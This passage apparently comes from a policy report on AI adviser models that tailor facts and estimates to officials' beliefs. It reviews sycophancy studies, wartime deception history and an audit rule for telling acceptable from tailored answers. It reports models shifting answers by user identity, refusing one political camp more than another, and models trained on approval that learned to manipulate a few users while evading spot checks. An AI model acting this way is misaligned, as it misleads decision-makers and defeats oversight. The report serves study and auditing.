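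Checking only the final answer can also miss earlier tailoring. DeepSeek and Mistral declined most direct questions about abortion, but they had already replied to four statements of the user's views. DeepSeek's replies to the fourth statement averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Timoneda added this analysis after the main study and labels it exploratory. It suggests that a system could give an official a tailored view even if it declines to answer the direct question.

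### Which cues change the answer

In Timoneda's experiment, the users stated opinions on the topic itself, but models can change their answers in response to much less. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models survey questions and changed only the asker's introduction, for example "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." They then checked whether the answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

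When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 partisan questions. That share fell to 14–43% for a user introduced as a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% for one introduced as a progressive Democrat. The shift towards the conservative was roughly three times as large as the shift towards the progressive by number of questions, and eight times as large on the main measure, which uses the distance between the models' answers and each party's.

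Törnberg and Schimmel attribute much of this asymmetry to the models already leaning left, which leaves them little room to move further left. They also suspect that the models answer as if the asker leans left unless told otherwise. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, even when the prompt didn't introduce the asker. In a separate test, 94% of replies described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic.

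This complicates any audit. The obvious benchmark is the *identity-blind answer*, which a model gives when it knows nothing about the user's identity or beliefs. If the model assumes a particular kind of reader when it lacks this information, the benchmark is partly tailored too. The evidence that models do this is only suggestive, partly because a model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect what produced its answer.

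The direction of the asymmetry also depends on what researchers measure. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) assigned users a political identity and a position to argue for, sometimes one that their own side opposed. Models adopted a progressive position 80% of the time when a left-wing user argued for it and 46% when a radical-right user did. For conservative positions the figures were 37% and 11%, so models agreed more often with left-wing users even when those users argued for conservative positions. A model may predict that a conservative user wants a conservative answer and still give more weight to arguments from a left-wing user.

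Models also adopted a user's position more readily when the user seemed to be an expert. On the study's relative measure, they adopted conservative positions at a rate of 0.89 for expert users and 0.52 for users with little competence. An adviser model could therefore give two officials different replies to the same argument because one mentions a doctorate.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, told 21 models that the user was left-wing or right-wing and asked how far they agreed with 112 statements about Brazil. All 21 shifted their answers towards the user's side, and most shifted further for right-wing users. The shifts were largest on the economy and public security and smallest on democratic institutions and on corruption and justice. Larger models did not reliably shift more or less than smaller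 ones. Repeating the questions changed the overall scores very little, so random sampling cannot explain the shifts.

The study did not test whether the models omit facts that conflict with the user's views, because the models could reply only with one of five levels of agreement. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), an article from the news agency of the study's funder, overstates the result by reporting that the models omitted such facts.

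Checking for omissions requires full replies from the model. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write short commentaries on 450 invented news items, some about diplomacy. Each item contained evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position, and three judge models flagged commentaries that left out one side's facts. A similar check could reveal whether an adviser model gives two ministers different parts of the same evidence.

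Fu and colleagues also separated two cues that earlier studies had often mixed: a description of the user's political group and an opinion in the user's own words. A model's response to one cue did not reliably predict its response to the other, so an audit that tests only job titles could pass a model that changes its answer when a minister states a view. When both cues were present, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the shifts from each cue alone.

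Giving the model a political persona of its own changed its starting position but had limited effect on how far it then moved towards the user's. Telling a ministry's AI adviser to be a hawk, a dove or a centrist may therefore do little to stop it tailoring its answers to each official.

These tests rarely involve politicians. In a partial exception, *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots biographical details of German politicians and voters and got sycophantic answers. Personas from some parties, including the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, had a stronger effect than others. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and no politician took part.

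Timoneda cites evidence that sustained argument over several turns produces two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. Most single-question tests would therefore underestimate a model's sycophancy toward an official who spends twenty minutes pressing a case.

### Factual answers and the way people write

Most of this research tests the opinions models give, but officials mainly need facts and estimates. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) came closer to this need in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* by adding the same factual questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The questions, whose correct answers never depended on who was asking, covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent.

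Kearney and colleagues compared the answers that two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave people of different ages, ethnicities and genders. On some topics, the answers differed between groups on more than half of the questions. Older people got more conservative answers to politically charged questions than younger people did. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit, although gender did not affect eligibility.

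"Differed" here means that the difference was statistically significant. With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference can meet that standard. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. In medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues chose the questions on which each model was least certain, which probably raised the share of affected questions. That choice arguably makes the results more relevant to this report, because a model should also be uncertain about a crisis estimate.

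The experiment does not fully support the paper's title, because the models could have responded to what people said rather than how they wrote. Some people may have stated their age or ethnicity outright, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The distinction has limited practical importance for an audit, because removing an official's name and job title from a prompt would leave both kinds of cue in place.

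### Training that rewards approval

Training experiments show how a model could learn to treat a few users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest, so a spot check of random conversations would have found almost no manipulation.

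That work trained models directly on the approval of simulated people, whereas commercial developers combine feedback with many other training goals. Later studies have found unequal treatment in deployed systems, such as in Claude's answers on abortion and Grok's on Catalonia, but they cannot identify the cause. Timoneda notes that outside observers usually cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from training, a system prompt or a filter. Sycophancy learned from approval is a plausible explanation for answers that follow the user's views, but a less natural one for a system that answers one political camp and refuses the other.

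### Whether tailored answers move people

Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% and shifted voters' preferences between candidates. It is less clear whether tailoring the conversations to the individual makes them more persuasive.

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two humans. Without those details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the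 change in people's attitudes, while other changes to training and prompting had far larger effects.

The larger study is better evidence on personalisation because it compared personalised AI messages with other AI messages. Salvi's headline figure compares a personalised AI with an ordinary human debater, so it mixes the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating an AI rather than a human.

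However, both studies measured how well a model could move people towards a position it had been assigned, so neither tests belief-tailoring. A sycophantic adviser does harm by leaving the official's view unchanged when an honest answer might have corrected it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on personal dilemmas. The models endorsed the user's actions about 49% more often than the humans did. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the model more.

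Personal quarrels are very different from national security questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a more neutral task, in which participants tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers while an AI supplied examples. When the AI chose examples that fitted a participant's current guess, participants grew more confident without getting closer to the rule. Participants who saw randomly chosen valid examples found the rule about five times as often. Participants did about as badly with an ordinary model given no special instructions as with one told to be sycophantic. All the examples the ordinary model gave were true, so checking each for accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

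Answers that disagree with the reader are also at a disadvantage. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive when researchers led people to see it as biased against their party. An official might similarly dismiss an honest adviser as hostile and trust one that agrees with them.

Together, these studies make it likely that tailored answers strengthen people's confidence in their existing views. They do not establish how large the effect would be on ministers, who have staff, rival sources of advice, and often years of experience with the subject.

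### What researchers have not tested

No study here gave an adviser model to serving officials who then had to reach a joint decision, and none used classified material. The experiments mostly tested opinions or fixed-format answers. A test closer to the escort case would have a model estimate the probability that a rival backs down, using the same intelligence each time and varying only what the official appears to believe. Without such a test, it is hard to say whether crisis estimates would shift to fit the official's beliefs. Most of the systems that answered followed the user on abortion, but most did not on climate change.

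A model might change its answers about a naval crisis to fit the user, because there is no scientific consensus to constrain them and the evidence usually supports more than one reading. But it might not if asked for a probability, which may lead it to weigh evidence, whereas "should abortion be legal?" invites it to take a side. Models deployed in government might behave differently again, since these studies tested models without the stored memories, department files and ministry instructions that an official's adviser may use.

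Developers' own evaluations only partly address whether models change their answers to fit the user. According to Timoneda, OpenAI grades its models on about 500 political prompts, each written with five different slants, and Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired prompts and compares the replies. Both evaluations use single questions and vary the prompt but not the user. Neither OpenAI's published rules for its models nor Anthropic's account of its evaluation explains how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

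Results also go out of date quickly. Timoneda tested the versions available in July 2026, and the two Grok releases, only five months apart, behaved quite differently. A government that relies on published findings would often be reading about a model its officials no longer use. Timoneda estimates that rerunning the scripts on one system costs a modest amount, so a department could test each new release before its officials start using it.

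## What counterintelligence learned from comparing channels

Intelligence services have long had a problem like the cabinet's. Information reaches decision-makers through many *channels*, such as agents, intercepted messages and diplomats, and an adversary may be using some of them to mislead. (With an adviser model, each official's conversations form one channel.) In the late 1970s the CIA's Office of Research and Development hired consultants to examine deception, and one of the resulting studies set out ten maxims. One of these, Jones's Lemma, is named after R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. According to the lemma, deception becomes harder as the target gets more channels, but the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

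The first half of the lemma is largely a matter of probability. Suppose a country is hiding plans for an attack, and each channel it does not control has a 30% chance of giving the target a credible sign of the truth. The target has a 70% chance of receiving nothing that contradicts the false story if there is one such channel, but only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) if there are five independent ones.

Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, reports that people are more confident in conclusions drawn from a small amount of consistent evidence than in those drawn from a large amount of partly conflicting evidence. A deceiver who controls most of the channels can supply that consistency. Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, likewise puts strategic coherence first among the requirements of a deception campaign.

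However, a sign of the truth helps only if someone believes it. Heuer cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Some fairly specific warning was available in every case, yet deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it. Even allowing for unrecorded failures, the cases suggest that many channels protect a target much less than the probabilities alone would imply.

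### Many agents under one controller

In the Second World War, German intelligence officers received reports from a network of agents in Britain, not knowing that MI5, the British security service, ran it. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claims that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He chaired the Twenty Committee, which supervised everything the agents sent, including their answers to German questions.

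A German officer who compared two agents' reports was therefore comparing two messages that the same committee had approved. If they agreed, it was because the British had made them compatible. Careful comparison could even mislead him further, because each agent's report made the others more credible.

The British compared what their agents had sent with what German officers then told one another by radio, which British codebreakers were reading. Norman Holmes Pearson, who had worked in American counter-espionage, wrote in his foreword to Masterman's book that this was the test of any deception plan. Reading the traffic also alerted the British to new spies. The channel was independent in a way that the agents' reports were not, because the Germans did not know that anyone was reading their messages and so had no reason to write them for a British audience.

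The Allies used the network to support Fortitude South, the plan to make Germany believe that the Normandy landings would be followed by a larger invasion near Calais. According to *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), the Allies combined agents' reports with rumours, simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and aerial bombing. Powerful German forces stayed around Calais for six weeks after the landings. The false story reached Germany through several kinds of channel, so a German analyst who distrusted agents could have found support for it elsewhere.

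It is hard to say how much the agents contributed, because German leaders already expected an attack near Calais. The deception was also incomplete, since German forces remained spread from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place the result about three quarters of the way from utter confusion to complete misdirection.

Once the Germans trusted an agent, they were reluctant to stop. Heuer, drawing on Masterman, describes how the British tried to discredit one of their own double agents to make the others look more reliable. They had him behave more and more suspiciously, but the Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides.

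Masterman was describing his own work, and he later supported publication partly to restore public confidence in the secret services. But the Allies checked German intelligence records after the war, and Pearson writes that they found no reason to doubt the British account. Pearson is less convincing when he dismisses conflicting German accounts as "proof of the deception", because by that reasoning no German testimony could count against the British version.

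### A spy ring that seemed too good

Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake and doubted genuine sources. In the 1930s it recruited Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross from Cambridge University, and all five went on to work in sensitive parts of the British state. *The Cambridge Spy Ring* (Ericson, 2026), a review in a CIA journal, calls the affair the greatest counter-intelligence disaster in British history. Yet for much of the Second World War, officers in Moscow suspected that the British were running the five as double agents.

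Soviet intelligence officers based their suspicion of Philby on two kinds of comparison, according to a New York Review of Books essay on three books that draw on Soviet files and the memories of retired officers. In one, they had him write his life story repeatedly and checked the versions against each other for details that did not match.

The other was to compare his reports with what Moscow believed about British intelligence. In 1940 he told Moscow that his superiors had asked him to set up a training school for saboteurs. His readers could not believe that the British secret service lacked one already, or that it would give the job to a beginner. Later, when he headed the section that worked against the Soviet Union, they asked him for a list of British spies in Russia. He answered that there were none, and they took this as proof that he was working for the British. They mistook truthful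 reports for lies because their beliefs about British intelligence were wrong.

The material from the five was suspect partly because it was so consistent, according to the writer Ben Macintyre, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*. He says its quality and quantity also raised suspicion. Elena Modrzhinskaya, an officer known for unmasking conspiracies, concluded in a dossier that all five were double agents. Her report probably dates from April 1943, the date given in *TRIPLEX* (West and Tsarev, 2009), a collection of documents from Soviet intelligence archives that includes the report itself. The New York Review of Books places it in 1944. West and Tsarev also write that analysts searched thousands of letters, reports and photographs for signs of deception before accepting the material as authentic.

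Moscow's difficulty was that agreement could not settle the question. Honest agents in different departments would tend to agree because they were describing the same government, while double agents would agree because one controller had prepared their material. Suppose Moscow thought a British plot was 50% likely, and expected the reports to agree 90% of the time if the agents were honest and 95% of the time if they were not. After finding that the reports agreed, it should have put the chance of a plot at

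0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

All that comparison would have moved the estimate by about one percentage point.

Better evidence would have been something that a genuine spy might send but a British controller would not. Blunt passed on a list of agents MI5 had recruited inside foreign embassies in London, which the MI5 officer who compiled it had begged him to destroy after reading. If Moscow thought a genuine spy had a 60% chance of sending such a list and a controller only a 5% chance of allowing it, receiving the list would have cut the estimated chance of a plot from 50% to about 8%. Cairncross's information about German tanks was valuable in battle but less useful as evidence, because a British controller might well have been willing to share it with an ally against Germany.

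The officers who made the comparisons also had a reason to find a plot. Stalin had ordered every unit to expose enemies, and a unit that found none risked looking disloyal itself. The search also took time away from intelligence work. Moscow's chief officer in London spent hours defending his agents, and Philby wrote autobiographies when he could have been passing on secrets. Moscow eventually cleared the five, moved Modrzhinskaya to another department and promoted her to colonel.

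### When the source controls the check

The British could have discovered Philby in 1945, when Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, offered to defect. Volkov could have given them information about Soviet agents that did not depend on what the agents said about themselves. But MI6, the foreign intelligence service, chose Philby to handle the case. As Ericson recounts, Philby warned his Soviet handler and then delayed, which gave a Soviet team time to drug Volkov and fly him and his wife to Moscow for execution.

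A check that began outside Britain did better. In the late 1940s, American codebreakers on a project called Venona started to decipher wartime Soviet messages. The messages revealed a spy in the British embassy in Washington, and by spring 1951 investigators were close to identifying him as Maclean. Venona had produced independent evidence, but Philby, whom it also threatened, was by then MI6's representative in Washington and kept Moscow informed of the investigators' progress. Burgess and Maclean fled in May.

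MI5 had the same difficulty when it tried to work out what the spies had given away. It relied heavily on interviews with Blunt and Cairncross, and eventually concluded that Blunt had used his apparent cooperation to protect others. West and Tsarev argue that the only accurate answers were in Moscow's archives, because Moscow had kept what the spies sent.

An official who asks an adviser model to check its own answer makes a milder version of this mistake, because any opinions that shaped the first answer are still in the conversation when the model writes the second.

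### False alarms

Moscow's error was not unusual. In ten of the cases Whaley studied, the target got hold of detailed military plans before an attack. The targets believed all five sets that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine leaks. Ten cases are too few to support a general rate. Heuer adds a more recent example from November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat made the visit.

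Heuer thinks analysts find deception an appealing explanation because it is orderly. It replaces accidents and blunders with a plan, and finding a plan makes the analyst look perceptive. Once analysts suspect deception, they can make almost any evidence fit. They can read agreement between two sources as a sign that a controller has coordinated them, and disagreement as a sign that the controller wants to cause confusion.

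People who watch for a particular danger also tend to overestimate how likely it is. An office set up to look for belief-tailoring may therefore see it in answers that differ only because of random sampling or software updates.

Heuer is sceptical of two common remedies. One is to collect more information. In the experiments he reviews, extra information generally made people much more confident in their judgements but no more accurate, because they interpreted it to fit what they already thought. The other is to tell analysts to be more alert. Alert analysts tend to dismiss evidence that looks odd, but when a deception is built on their expectations, the odd evidence is likely to be true.

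He recommends that analysts write down several explanations, including innocent ones, and ask how much more likely each piece of evidence would be under one explanation than another. The calculation about Philby and his friends applies this test. Analysts should also ask what they would expect to see if an explanation were true and whether any of it is missing. People are bad at noticing what is missing unless prompted. In one experiment, specialists who were given a diagram of the ways a complex system could fail overlooked missing branches that they should have noticed easily.

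Heuer also warns against judging evidence one item at a time. Before the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, American analysts compared each day's reports with those of the day before and never assessed the evidence as a whole. An official who reads an adviser's answers one by one over several months has the same difficulty. For problems too large for one analyst, Heuer suggests a small permanent staff to develop the case for deception, while others develop the case against it. He presents this as an idea to explore and does not claim it has been shown to work.

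Detecting tailored advice may not undo its effect on the official who received it. In another experiment Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received randomly assigned scores. Even after the experimenters told them the scores were random, they still judged their own ability in line with those scores. A minister who learns that the adviser tailored its 65% estimate may similarly go on believing that the rival will probably back down, because the supporting arguments still seem convincing.

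### Several reports with one origin

Reports can agree even when nobody is deceiving anyone, if they all repeat the same original. Intelligence officers call this *circular reporting*. For example, an agent hears a rumour and tells two contacts, who each pass it to a different service. Both services share it with a third, where an analyst counts two confirmations of a story that nobody has checked. Wartime Lisbon offered many opportunities for this. In a novel that Pearson quotes, Masterman describes the neutral city as a place where spies from both sides bought and sold information, most of it false.

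The error can be large. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an analyst begins with no opinion either way. One report that an attack is coming should make the analyst 80% confident. Three independent sources that agree should raise this to

0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%.

If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, the probability that they are correct is still 80%. An analyst who thinks they are independent will put the chance of error at 1.5% when it is really 20%, thirteen times as high. Heuer notes that once people accept a source, they tend to treat it as completely reliable, so the analyst may have been overconfident even before the second and third reports arrived.

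The remedy is to trace each report to its origin and count the separate origins. An adviser model can make this harder. Suppose it gives one official an estimate of 65%, and an aide copies the figure into a departmental memo without saying where it came from. The department adds the memo to the library the model searches. A week later, the model gives another official the same 65% and cites the memo. When the two officials compare notes, their figures match and one of them has an official document as support, but both figures came from the first conversation.

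### How the comparison carries over to an adviser model

Franklin Roosevelt compared sources to check on his own advisers rather than to catch enemy agents. The historian Arthur Schlesinger and the political scientist Richard Neustadt both describe how he gave people overlapping assignments, kept private contacts outside official reporting lines and checked what one adviser told him against what he had heard from others. Aides who brought him hard-won information sometimes found that he already had it. An adviser who slanted the facts therefore ran a real risk of being caught.

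Roosevelt's method worked because he heard from many advisers himself and could notice when they contradicted each other. When many officials consult the same adviser model, none of them sees every answer it gives, so nobody can notice the contradictions unless someone collects the answers.

A deceiver who keeps every channel consistent can survive comparison, as the British did for years during the war, but one who tells each listener what they want to hear creates contradictions that comparison can reveal. In the escort case, the adviser gave hawks an estimate of 65% and doves 20%, which cannot both be its honest assessment of the same evidence.

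It is easier to catch a model tailoring its answers to each official's beliefs by comparing those answers than it is to catch a well-run deception that way. The Twenty Committee kept track of what each agent had said so that their reports would not conflict. A sycophantic model that handles each conversation separately has no such record, so it will contradict itself whenever it fits its answers to officials who hold opposing views. Comparing answers would not expose a model that gave every official the same false estimate, because the answers would agree.

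But some deceivers do not need consistent channels. Daniel and colleagues distinguish misleading deceptions, which make one wrong possibility look certain, from ambiguity-increasing deceptions, which keep several possibilities open. To protect the Normandy landings, the Allies also threatened invasions of Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more convincing than others, but together the threats helped keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans. Before the 1943 invasion of Sicily, the British created similar ambiguity about timing by simulating two postponements of invasions they never intended to carry out.

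The Germans already knew that their reports about these threats conflicted, and comparing them would not have shown which to believe. Officials who discover that their adviser estimated 65% to one of them and 20% to another are in a similar position. They know that something is wrong but still lack a reliable estimate, and they may put off the decision while they look for one, which would suit a sender who wanted delay.

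### Why agreement between officials proves little

Comparison is much less informative when the answers match. If two officials both receive an estimate of 40%, both answers came from one model, probably working from the same training and many of the same documents. If the model has misjudged the rival state, both estimates will be wrong. The officials may still take the match as confirmation, as the German officers did when they took several agents under British control for several sources.

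If a hawk and a dove get the same estimate, the model probably did not fit it to their views, and random sampling probably did not produce it either. But the officials learn nothing from the match about whether the estimate is right. In the earlier calculation, three matching answers from one model that is right 80% of the time justify only 80% confidence, and three hundred would justify no more.

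Consulting several models helps less than it appears to, because the models may share errors. Developers train them on much of the same text and use similar methods to make them agreeable. The models may also respond to the same cue, and in the Brazilian study of 21 models, every one shifted its answers towards the user's side. A minister who argues for the escort and then asks three models about it could get three favourable answers because all three received the same argument. To learn whether the minister's views influenced the answers, someone would have to ask the models the same question without those views.

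Human advisers offer a more independent check if they reached their conclusions without the model. Roosevelt could check one adviser's account against another's because each had their own contacts. But if today's advisers draft papers with the same model the minister uses, a minister who checks the model's answer against a staff paper may be comparing the model with itself. The minister can tell only if staff record which judgements in the paper came from the model.

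## Deciding which differences between answers are acceptable

An AI adviser's answers to six officials will differ in almost every line. Many of these differences are acceptable, because the officials asked different things, do different jobs and may have access to different secrets. Auditors need a rule that separates acceptable differences from belief-tailoring, and they should write it before they see any answers. If they wait, they can choose a rule that confirms what they already suspect.

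The wording of a single answer often isn't enough to show whether a difference is acceptable. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, sort covert influence by language models into ten categories and point out that the same phrase can be supportive in one context and manipulative in another. One of their examples is "You always ask such insightful questions. You should trust your instincts on this." This is encouragement when said to a nervous official drafting a speech, but advice to stop checking when said to a minister about to send warships into a strait.

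### What may vary, and with what

To identify an answer's core claims, it helps to ask whether each statement could be true or false, and whether a reasonable official might decide differently if it were changed or missing. "The rival has fuel for 30 days" passes both tests. "Good question" fails both, and a statement about the colour of the rival's ships passes only the first.

| Difference | What it may vary with | Limit |
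|---|---|---|
| Language and tone | The reader's language, expertise and taste | "Likely" for one reader and "possible" for another is a difference in probability |
| Depth | The reader's time and the detail they ask for | The short version keeps the estimate and the main risks |
| Role-specific detail | The reader's job | Details for one job cannot contradict details for another |
| Withheld classified material | Clearance | What remains must not mislead |
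| Emphasis | The question and the reader's job | It must not bury a core claim |
| Omitted risks | Clearance and the question | A risk that could change the decision goes to everyone cleared to know it |
| Probabilities | Evidence and date | Never the reader's opinion |
| Facts | Evidence and date | Never the reader's opinion |
| Recommendations | The official's stated aims and legal powers | They must follow from the same facts and probabilities |

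Differences due to security clearance need the most care in practice. Suppose the open evidence gives a 40% chance that the rival state will back down, but adding an intercepted message that only three of the six officials may see raises it to 55%. The model can honestly give either figure, depending on which evidence it has. The simplest arrangement is to keep the intercept out of the other officials' conversations, so that the model estimates 40% from what they are allowed to know. If the model can read the intercept in every conversation but has instructions not to mention it, giving those officials an unexplained 55% hints at the secret, and giving them 40% contradicts its own evidence. The model should also state the classification of the material behind each estimate, so that an official with lower clearance knows a colleague may have a better estimate.

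### The rule

Let *C*(*A*) stand for the core claims in an answer *A* from model version *v*. Write *q* for the question, *e* for the evidence, *t* for the date, *r* for the reader's role, *l* for their clearance level and *u* for their beliefs. For any two sets of beliefs *u* and *u*′, the rule requires

P*ᵥ*(*C*(*A*) | *q*, *e*, *t*, *r*, *l*, *u*) = P*ᵥ*(*C*(*A*) | *q*, *e*, *t*, *r*, *l*, *u*′).

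When officials with the same role and clearance ask the same question on the same date, with the same evidence, the core claims in the answers should not depend on the officials' beliefs. This rule compares the chances of getting each answer, rather than single answers, because a model's answers vary by chance. If a hawk is told 42% and a dove is told 38%, both may have had the same chances of getting either figure. A model that averages 65% for hawks and 20% for doves breaks the rule.

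Holding the role constant is not enough, because the defence and finance ministers have different roles and the formula alone would let an adviser model give them different odds. Roles also tend to go with opinions, and a model may infer that a defence minister is a hawk. The rule should therefore add that a reader's role can affect which core claims an answer includes, but not the content of those claims. If both ministers get odds based on the same evidence on the same day, the odds should match.

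Auditors should treat differently worded questions as the same question when the answer to one determines the answer to the other. Suppose a hawk asks how likely the rival is to back down and gets 65%, while a dove asks how likely it is to hold firm and gets 80%. These answers are inconsistent because they add up to 145%, when the two probabilities should total 100%.

Separating a belief from evidence is harder. An official who writes "I've always thought they would fold" has expressed a belief, while one who pastes in a new report on the rival's fuel stocks has supplied evidence that should change the model's estimate. An official who offers no new facts but makes a good argument, perhaps that the model has misread a treaty, falls between the two. A good adviser would change its answer. But if the argument is sound, the model should reach the same conclusion when a dovish official asks it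 to consider the point, because the argument's soundness doesn't depend on who is asking.

A belief can itself be evidence. A minister who spent twenty years as a diplomat in the rival's capital may know something that never reached the files, and it would be odd for an adviser to ignore her judgement. The adviser can take that judgement into account without breaking the rule, provided that it gives the judgement the same weight when advising her colleagues and tells them where it came from. It would break the rule by raising the odds only in her copy.

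### Would the officials object?

Most officials will never read a formula, so a department could use a plainer test and ask whether the officials would object if they read one another's answers. The finance minister would probably not mind if the defence minister's answer had three extra paragraphs on missile ranges. She would have good reason to complain if his answer gave odds of 65% where hers gave 20%, or if it included a warning about insurance that hers left out. The objections that count are that an official was told something different, or was not told something she would have wanted to know.

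The test can mislead, because officials may object for poor reasons, such as a colleague getting a more flattering reply, or miss an omission that a specialist would spot. Officials with different clearances can't lawfully read each other's answers, so someone cleared for everything has to imagine how they would react. The test works best for explaining the rule and arguing about close cases, and it can't replace measurement.

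### Hard cases

Recommendations can differ a great deal without any tailoring. Suppose the escort brings a gain *G* if the rival backs down and a loss *L* if it does not. If the rival has a 40% chance of backing down, the escort is worthwhile when 0.4*G* is greater than 0.6*L*, which means the gain must be more than one and a half times the loss. If a minister says that open shipping matters twice as much to her as avoiding a clash, the adviser should recommend sending the escort. It should advise a minister who weighs the two equally against sending it. The adviser has given both ministers the same odds and applied each one's priorities.

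This holds only for aims that officials have stated. If an adviser guesses a minister's priorities from her party, it lets her presumed beliefs decide the recommendation. It could instead tell both ministers that the escort makes sense only if they value the gain at more than one and a half times the loss.

Officials also ask for one-sided work. A minister may want to rehearse an argument or test a plan against the strongest objections. A model contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) allows for this by requiring neutral answers "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective". A hawkish tone does not count as such a request. "Make the strongest case for the escort" is a different question from "should we send the escort?", so a different answer is fine. The facts in it must still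 be true, and a dove who made the same request should get an equally strong case. The text should be labelled as one-sided, because a colleague who receives it by email won't see the request that produced it.

Two answers can both be true and still mislead. Suppose the best estimate is a 40% chance that the rival backs down, taking into account two recent facts: its navy is short of fuel, and its president has staked his reputation on the blockade. The shortage doubles the odds of backing down and the pledge halves them, so the two effects cancel out. The adviser tells the hawk only about the fuel and the dove only about the pledge. The odds of 40 to 60 then become 80 to 60 (57%) for the hawk and 20 to 60 (25%) for the dove. If each needs at least 50% to support the escort, the hawk votes for it and the dove votes against it, although both reasoned correctly from what they read.

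That is why omissions count as core claims. A short answer has to leave some facts out, but the adviser can rank facts by how far each would move the estimate and omit the least important ones for everybody. It could misjudge which facts matter most, though the error would at least be the same for every reader.

Differences caused by new intelligence are easier to judge. Suppose one official asks on Monday and gets 40%, an intercept arrives on Tuesday, and another official asks on Wednesday and gets 55%. That difference is acceptable. The adviser would break the rule only if the first official asked again on Wednesday, with the same clearance, and still got 40% because he is a dove. But even an acceptable difference can damage the decision, because the two officials may go into Thursday's meeting with different figures and, unless their answers are dated, won't know why. Staff need some way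 to send the update to everyone who asked earlier.

An adviser may answer one official and refuse another because of their clearance or role, as when a junior official asks for targeting data, but not because of the officials' opinions. Claude's greater readiness to answer strong conservatives in Timoneda's experiment would therefore be unacceptable. Auditors should record "no estimate" as a possible value of a core claim and compare how often each group gets it.

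Vague answers belong in the same category. Srivastav and colleagues list "strategic vagueness", such as "many factors could be involved", among their ten kinds of influence. They note that a reader may infer a certainty the text never expressed.

### The case for personalisation

Personalised advice is often better. A finance minister who receives four pages on missile ranges may miss the paragraph about shipping insurance, and a newcomer needs explanations that a general does not. Knowing what a reader believes can also help. If a dove thinks the rival's navy is twice its real size, an adviser that knows this can correct the error, whereas a standard briefing might never mention it. An auditor should allow such a correction as long as a hawk who made the same mistake would get it too.

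Personalising advice may also make officials more willing to consider it. A minister inclined to dismiss an honest estimate of 40% as hostile might keep reading if the answer opens by taking her concerns seriously.

There is some evidence that conversations with a model can inform people. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Around 44% of those who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views. Across 65 proposals, the average changes tended to go in the same direction as in earlier *deliberative polls*, in which citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the poll again. The experiment did not compare personalised answers with standard ones, so it is weaker evidence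 for tailoring answers than for the value of conversation in general.

Most of these benefits come from presentation, so an adviser can keep them without changing the substance. It could tell the hawk, "You're right that their navy is short of fuel. But their president has staked his reputation on this, and the odds that they back down are about 40%." It could tell the dove, "You're right that their president has staked his reputation on this. But their navy is short of fuel, and the odds that they back down are about 40%." Each version starts with what the reader already accepts, and both give the same two facts and the same odds.

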